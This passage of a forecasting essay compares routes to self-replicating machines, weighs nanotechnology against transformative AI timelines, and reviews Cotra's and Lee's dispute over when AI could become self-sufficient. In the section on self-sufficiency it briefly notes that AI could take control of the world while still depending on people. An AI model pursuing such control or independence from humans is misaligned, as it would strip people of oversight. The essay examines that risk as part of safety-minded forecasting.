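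Dan Luu, a software engineer, found a more general fault when he graded well-known futurists in *Futurist predictions*. He scored Kurzweil's predictions at 7 per cent accuracy, while an article had given the same list 86 per cent. Kurzweil had extended the exponential growth of computing to fields that did not share it. In 2001, for example, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year every year within a decade. Life expectancy in the United States was actually rising by about 0.2 years a year. Luu concluded that poor forecasters apply one big idea to everything and seldom study their own mistakes, while better ones know their subject in detail.

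Luu chose the better forecasters from memory, which could bias the comparison. Drexler also knew more about assemblers than almost anyone, but that detailed knowledge was not enough to make his forecast accurate.

Agreement among the early forecasters is weak evidence too, because many of them read one another. *A double feature on the Extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Drexler as members of the same online group. In 1995 Drexler and six other Extropians gave dates for self-replicating machines that consume asteroids.

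### What to watch on each route

On the bottom-up route, the most useful things to measure are closure, copying time and the cost of precise parts.

The list of things a machine still imports is a better measure to watch than closure by weight, which can mislead. Copying time should include the time to make the supplies. Observers should also wait for a third generation, because a first copy may pass a test but not work well enough to reproduce.

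Precise parts are already close to limiting robot production. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's output of each component with the number a robot needs. It finds that precision reducers are the scarcest. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The paper's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids produced in 2025.

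Falling reducer prices could mislead forecasters. Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly and accepting lower profits, which makes robots cheaper without bringing them closer to copying themselves. Hours of human work per reducer would be a better measure. Reducers must be accurate to micrometres but don't require clean rooms, so a robot that could make its own reducers would be a plausible early success for the bottom-up route.

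On the top-down route, the main measurements are the share of AI research that AI does and the returns to that research. Anthropic put the AI-led share at 26 per cent in August 2026. A related measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives the best time horizons as 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

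The first three yearly increases were eightfold, tenfold and ninefold. This growth is very fast but close to steady exponential growth, and developers were adding chips and staff throughout, so it is not yet evidence of an explosion.

The next indicators to watch are robots, chips and energy, because they show whether the change is spreading beyond data centres. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 81,000 four-legged robots, with output doubling every ten months. Output of robot arms, a much older product, took about eight years to double. The humanoid figure is the least reliable, because few are made and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

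None of these doubling times is a copying time, since people still build the robots. As a baseline, Denain and Rivière think that if robots became very useful at the end of 2027, ordinary managers and workers could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Output far above that would suggest that robots or AI managers had begun to speed up production.

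| Route | Reading in its favour | Reading against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | A third-generation copy that needs fewer imports than the first | Closure by weight rises, but the list of imports stays the same |
| Bottom-up, independent of AI | Copying gets faster while the control software stays the same | All the improvement comes from more capable AI |
| Top-down, in software | Doubling times shrink while the supply of chips grows steadily | AI does most of the research, but progress slows whenever chip supply does |
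| Top-down, in the physical world | Robot, chip and power output all grow faster each year | AI research speeds up for years, but factories do not |

### A race between two chances

Snodin gave a 1 to 2 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The midpoint of his range, 1.5 per cent, works out to about 0.08 per cent a year over roughly two decades.

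Let n be the yearly chance of advanced nanotechnology and a the yearly chance of transformative AI. Suppose both stay constant and neither technology affects the other. In the year when one of them finally arrives, the chance that it is nanotechnology is about

n/(n + a),

ignoring the tiny chance that both arrive in the same year. The fraction is the same every year, so it is also nanotechnology's chance of winning the race.

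| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Years until it is as likely as not | Chance that nanotechnology comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 7% |
| 5% | 14 | 1.5% |
| 15% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 3 | 0.4% |

Snodin gave transformative AI a 16 per cent chance by 2040, or about 1 per cent a year, which now looks far too low. The 5 and 20 per cent rows are assumptions. As a rough check, the median forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, in July 2026 was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030, which corresponds to a constant chance of about 15 per cent a year. Transformative AI could come later, since a general AI system would need time to change the world.

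The result does not depend much on whether advanced nanotechnology is possible. Snodin guessed that the chance it is possible was 20 to 70 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, n is 0.15 per cent if nanotechnology is possible and zero if it isn't, and the average result for the 5 per cent row is still 1.5 per cent.

A constant n is harder to defend. Snodin's median date, if the technology is possible, was 2110, which implies an average of about 0.8 per cent a year. Applying that rate from the start, with the same 50 per cent chance that the technology is possible, gives nanotechnology a 7 per cent chance of arriving first in the 5 per cent row and a 2 per cent chance in the 20 per cent row. These figures probably overstate its chances, because Snodin's median allowed for help from transformative AI.

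The weakest assumption is that the two technologies are independent. AI that isn't transformative could still speed up molecular design, as it has with proteins. But the progress that produced such AI would usually bring transformative AI closer too.

Meso-scale replicators need their own estimate. Snodin's estimate covers nanoscale machinery that assembles small molecules into cheap products, with a factory making roughly its own weight every three days or faster. A replicator with parts a tenth of a millimetre long would not count even if it copied itself every week, and it would avoid the chemistry that has held assemblers back. If its yearly chance of arriving were 1 per cent, an arbitrary figure, it would come before transformative AI 17 per cent of the time if AI's yearly chance were 5 per cent, and 5 per cent of the time if AI's were 20 per cent.

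Independence is even less plausible here. Like the Autofac, such a machine would probably need a capable AI to control it, and by the time AI is that capable, it may already be improving itself.

### Two clocks

A forecast of an AI takeoff needs separate timelines for cognitive and physical change. A company can copy a better model within hours, but Denain and Rivière found that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Two people who both expect "takeoff in 2030" may be predicting events a decade apart if one means cognitive change and the other means physical change.

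Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed milestones for both clocks in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She applies the same three to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on:

- **Adequacy.** Without people, the machines would still make some progress, however slowly.
- **Parity.** Removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people.
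- **Supremacy.** Removing the people would speed the work up.

If removing the people from a laboratory would cut its progress by 90 per cent, and removing the AI would cut it by 70 per cent, the laboratory has passed adequacy but not parity. The two figures can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and AI make each other more productive.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as AI and robots spread. The order of these milestones could indicate which route is being taken, because on the bottom-up route production would reach adequacy before research did. This is hard to test, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely manage it.

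The physical clock ends with what *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) calls a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population consists of AI systems that, together with the chips, mines, power plants and robots they depend on, could keep making more copies of themselves if every person died. AI and its industry, taken together, would then have complete closure. In the Planned Obsolescence version, the AI systems' work extends to mining the quartz for new chips.

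| Milestone | Clock | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones | Cognitive | Daniel Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (median) |
| First general AI system | Mainly cognitive | Metaculus | November 2030 (median) |
| Self-sufficient AI | Physical | Cotra | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Self-sufficient AI | Physical | Timothy B. Lee | Mid-2070s (median) |

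Kokotajlo's date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff. Three months earlier, his date was late 2029. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), events have moved about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, so each year of the scenario has taken about 13 to 17 months. The group also lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because developers have to train a model before they can benefit from better software.

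In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, differ by about 40 years on when AI will become self-sufficient, and nearly all of the difference is about how long the physical side will take. Lee says AI might well have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

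Lee's main evidence is that physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he visited a company that had useful sidewalk delivery robots, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still uncommon. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities and 100 million or more affordable robots.

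The forecast depends heavily on how quickly production doubles. Increasing output from 16,000 humanoids a year to 100 million would take between 12 and 13 doublings. Output would reach that level around 2031 if it doubled every six months, 2038 if it doubled every year and 2050 if it doubled every two years.

Lee would add that the number of working robots depends on how long they last as well as how many are made. Making 100 million a year would sustain fewer than 2 million if each wore out after a week, but eventually a billion if each lasted ten years. He would therefore watch repair costs as closely as production.

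Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee doubts that current robot hands are good enough. She wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows, but otherwise engineers still need to invent a better hand.

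They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all the chip industry's workers vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart it. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those jobs, because expanding chip production is so profitable, and that more general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is stronger for chip factories than for their thousands of obscure suppliers.

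The number of people the AI industry cannot do without would be a useful measurement for both of them. Cotra guesses that it is now tens of millions, but can imagine it falling to thousands, with AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks many more people would still be needed, because someone has to be at each mine and each broken cable to do the 1 per cent of the work that robots can't.

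Self-sufficiency is a poor deadline for safety work, though. An AI would need it to survive human extinction, but Cotra points out that AI could take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work.

Both forecasters also allow for a shortcut. Cotra thinks superhuman AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological replicators, which would avoid the need for hundreds of millions of humanoid robots. Lee thinks these replicators could take decades to develop. Robot sales cannot resolve this disagreement, because it depends on how hard the replicators are to invent.

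### Estimating how hard a technology is

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for it. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as its abilities, numbers, speed and access to machinery.
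3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Economists already ask how much AI would raise economic growth, but Epoch AI notes that growth figures can't be used to predict when a specific weapon or machine will arrive. Epoch AI found only one public example of the proposed method, Binder's design for a cheap solar power system.

An obvious objection is that forecasts of distant technology usually fail. Epoch AI judges futurists less harshly than Luu does and gives two successes, though it admits choosing them because they support its argument. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described worldwide communication by satellite about 19 years early. Both forecasts concerned what engineers could build, whereas Luu was looking for correct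 forecasts of when they would build it. Drexler could likewise be right about assemblers even though every early date for them was wrong.

Epoch AI argues that forecasters who can't model a superintelligence can still start with AIs that only match the best human experts. If a billion of these AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But this method only gives an upper limit on the time needed, because smarter AIs might need only five years even if the human-level ones would need 50.

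The method suits a meso-scale replicator well. Forecasters could define it as a machine that weighs about a gram, with most of its parts between a hundredth of a millimetre and a few millimetres long. It receives metal, plastic, electricity and finished chips. It must make and assemble everything else without manual help, copy itself within a week, and produce copies that still work in the third generation.

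A forecaster could assume 10,000 AIs, each as good as an expert engineer and running on one H100 chip. Together the chips would draw about 7 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large data centre uses. The AIs would have access to existing workshops that make tiny parts, with people or robots to run the equipment. In one version the AIs work at human speed, and in another they work a hundred times faster.

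The estimate depends on how many rounds of design and testing have to happen one after another. The engineers would have to make grippers that can let go of tiny parts, motors strong enough to overcome friction, and tools accurate enough to make both. Suppose, for illustration, that this takes 60 rounds, each with three weeks of design and three weeks of building and testing.

| Assumption | Weeks per round | Rounds | Total time |
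|---|---|---|---|
| AIs at human speed | 6 | 60 | 6.9 years |
| AIs a hundred times faster | 3.03 | 60 | 3.5 years |
| Faster AIs that also need half as many tests | 3.03 | 30 | 1.7 years |
| The same, with robots that build and test in a week | 1.03 | 30 | 7 months |
| Faster AIs, but a much harder problem than expected | 3.03 | 300 | 17 years |

Making the AIs a hundred times faster only halves the total time, because the workshops are no faster. The number of rounds matters much more, and engineers could improve the guess at that number now by counting how many rounds similar machines have needed.

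The copying time matters less than one might expect. Suppose a one-gram replicator takes four years to develop, while the total mass of ordinary robots starts at a million tonnes and doubles every year. If the replicator's total mass then doubled every week, it would overtake the robots' in about 45 weeks. If it doubled every two weeks, it would take about 91 weeks, less than a year longer. Either way, the replicators would need a continuing supply of chips, with at least a trillion for a million tonnes of one-gram machines.
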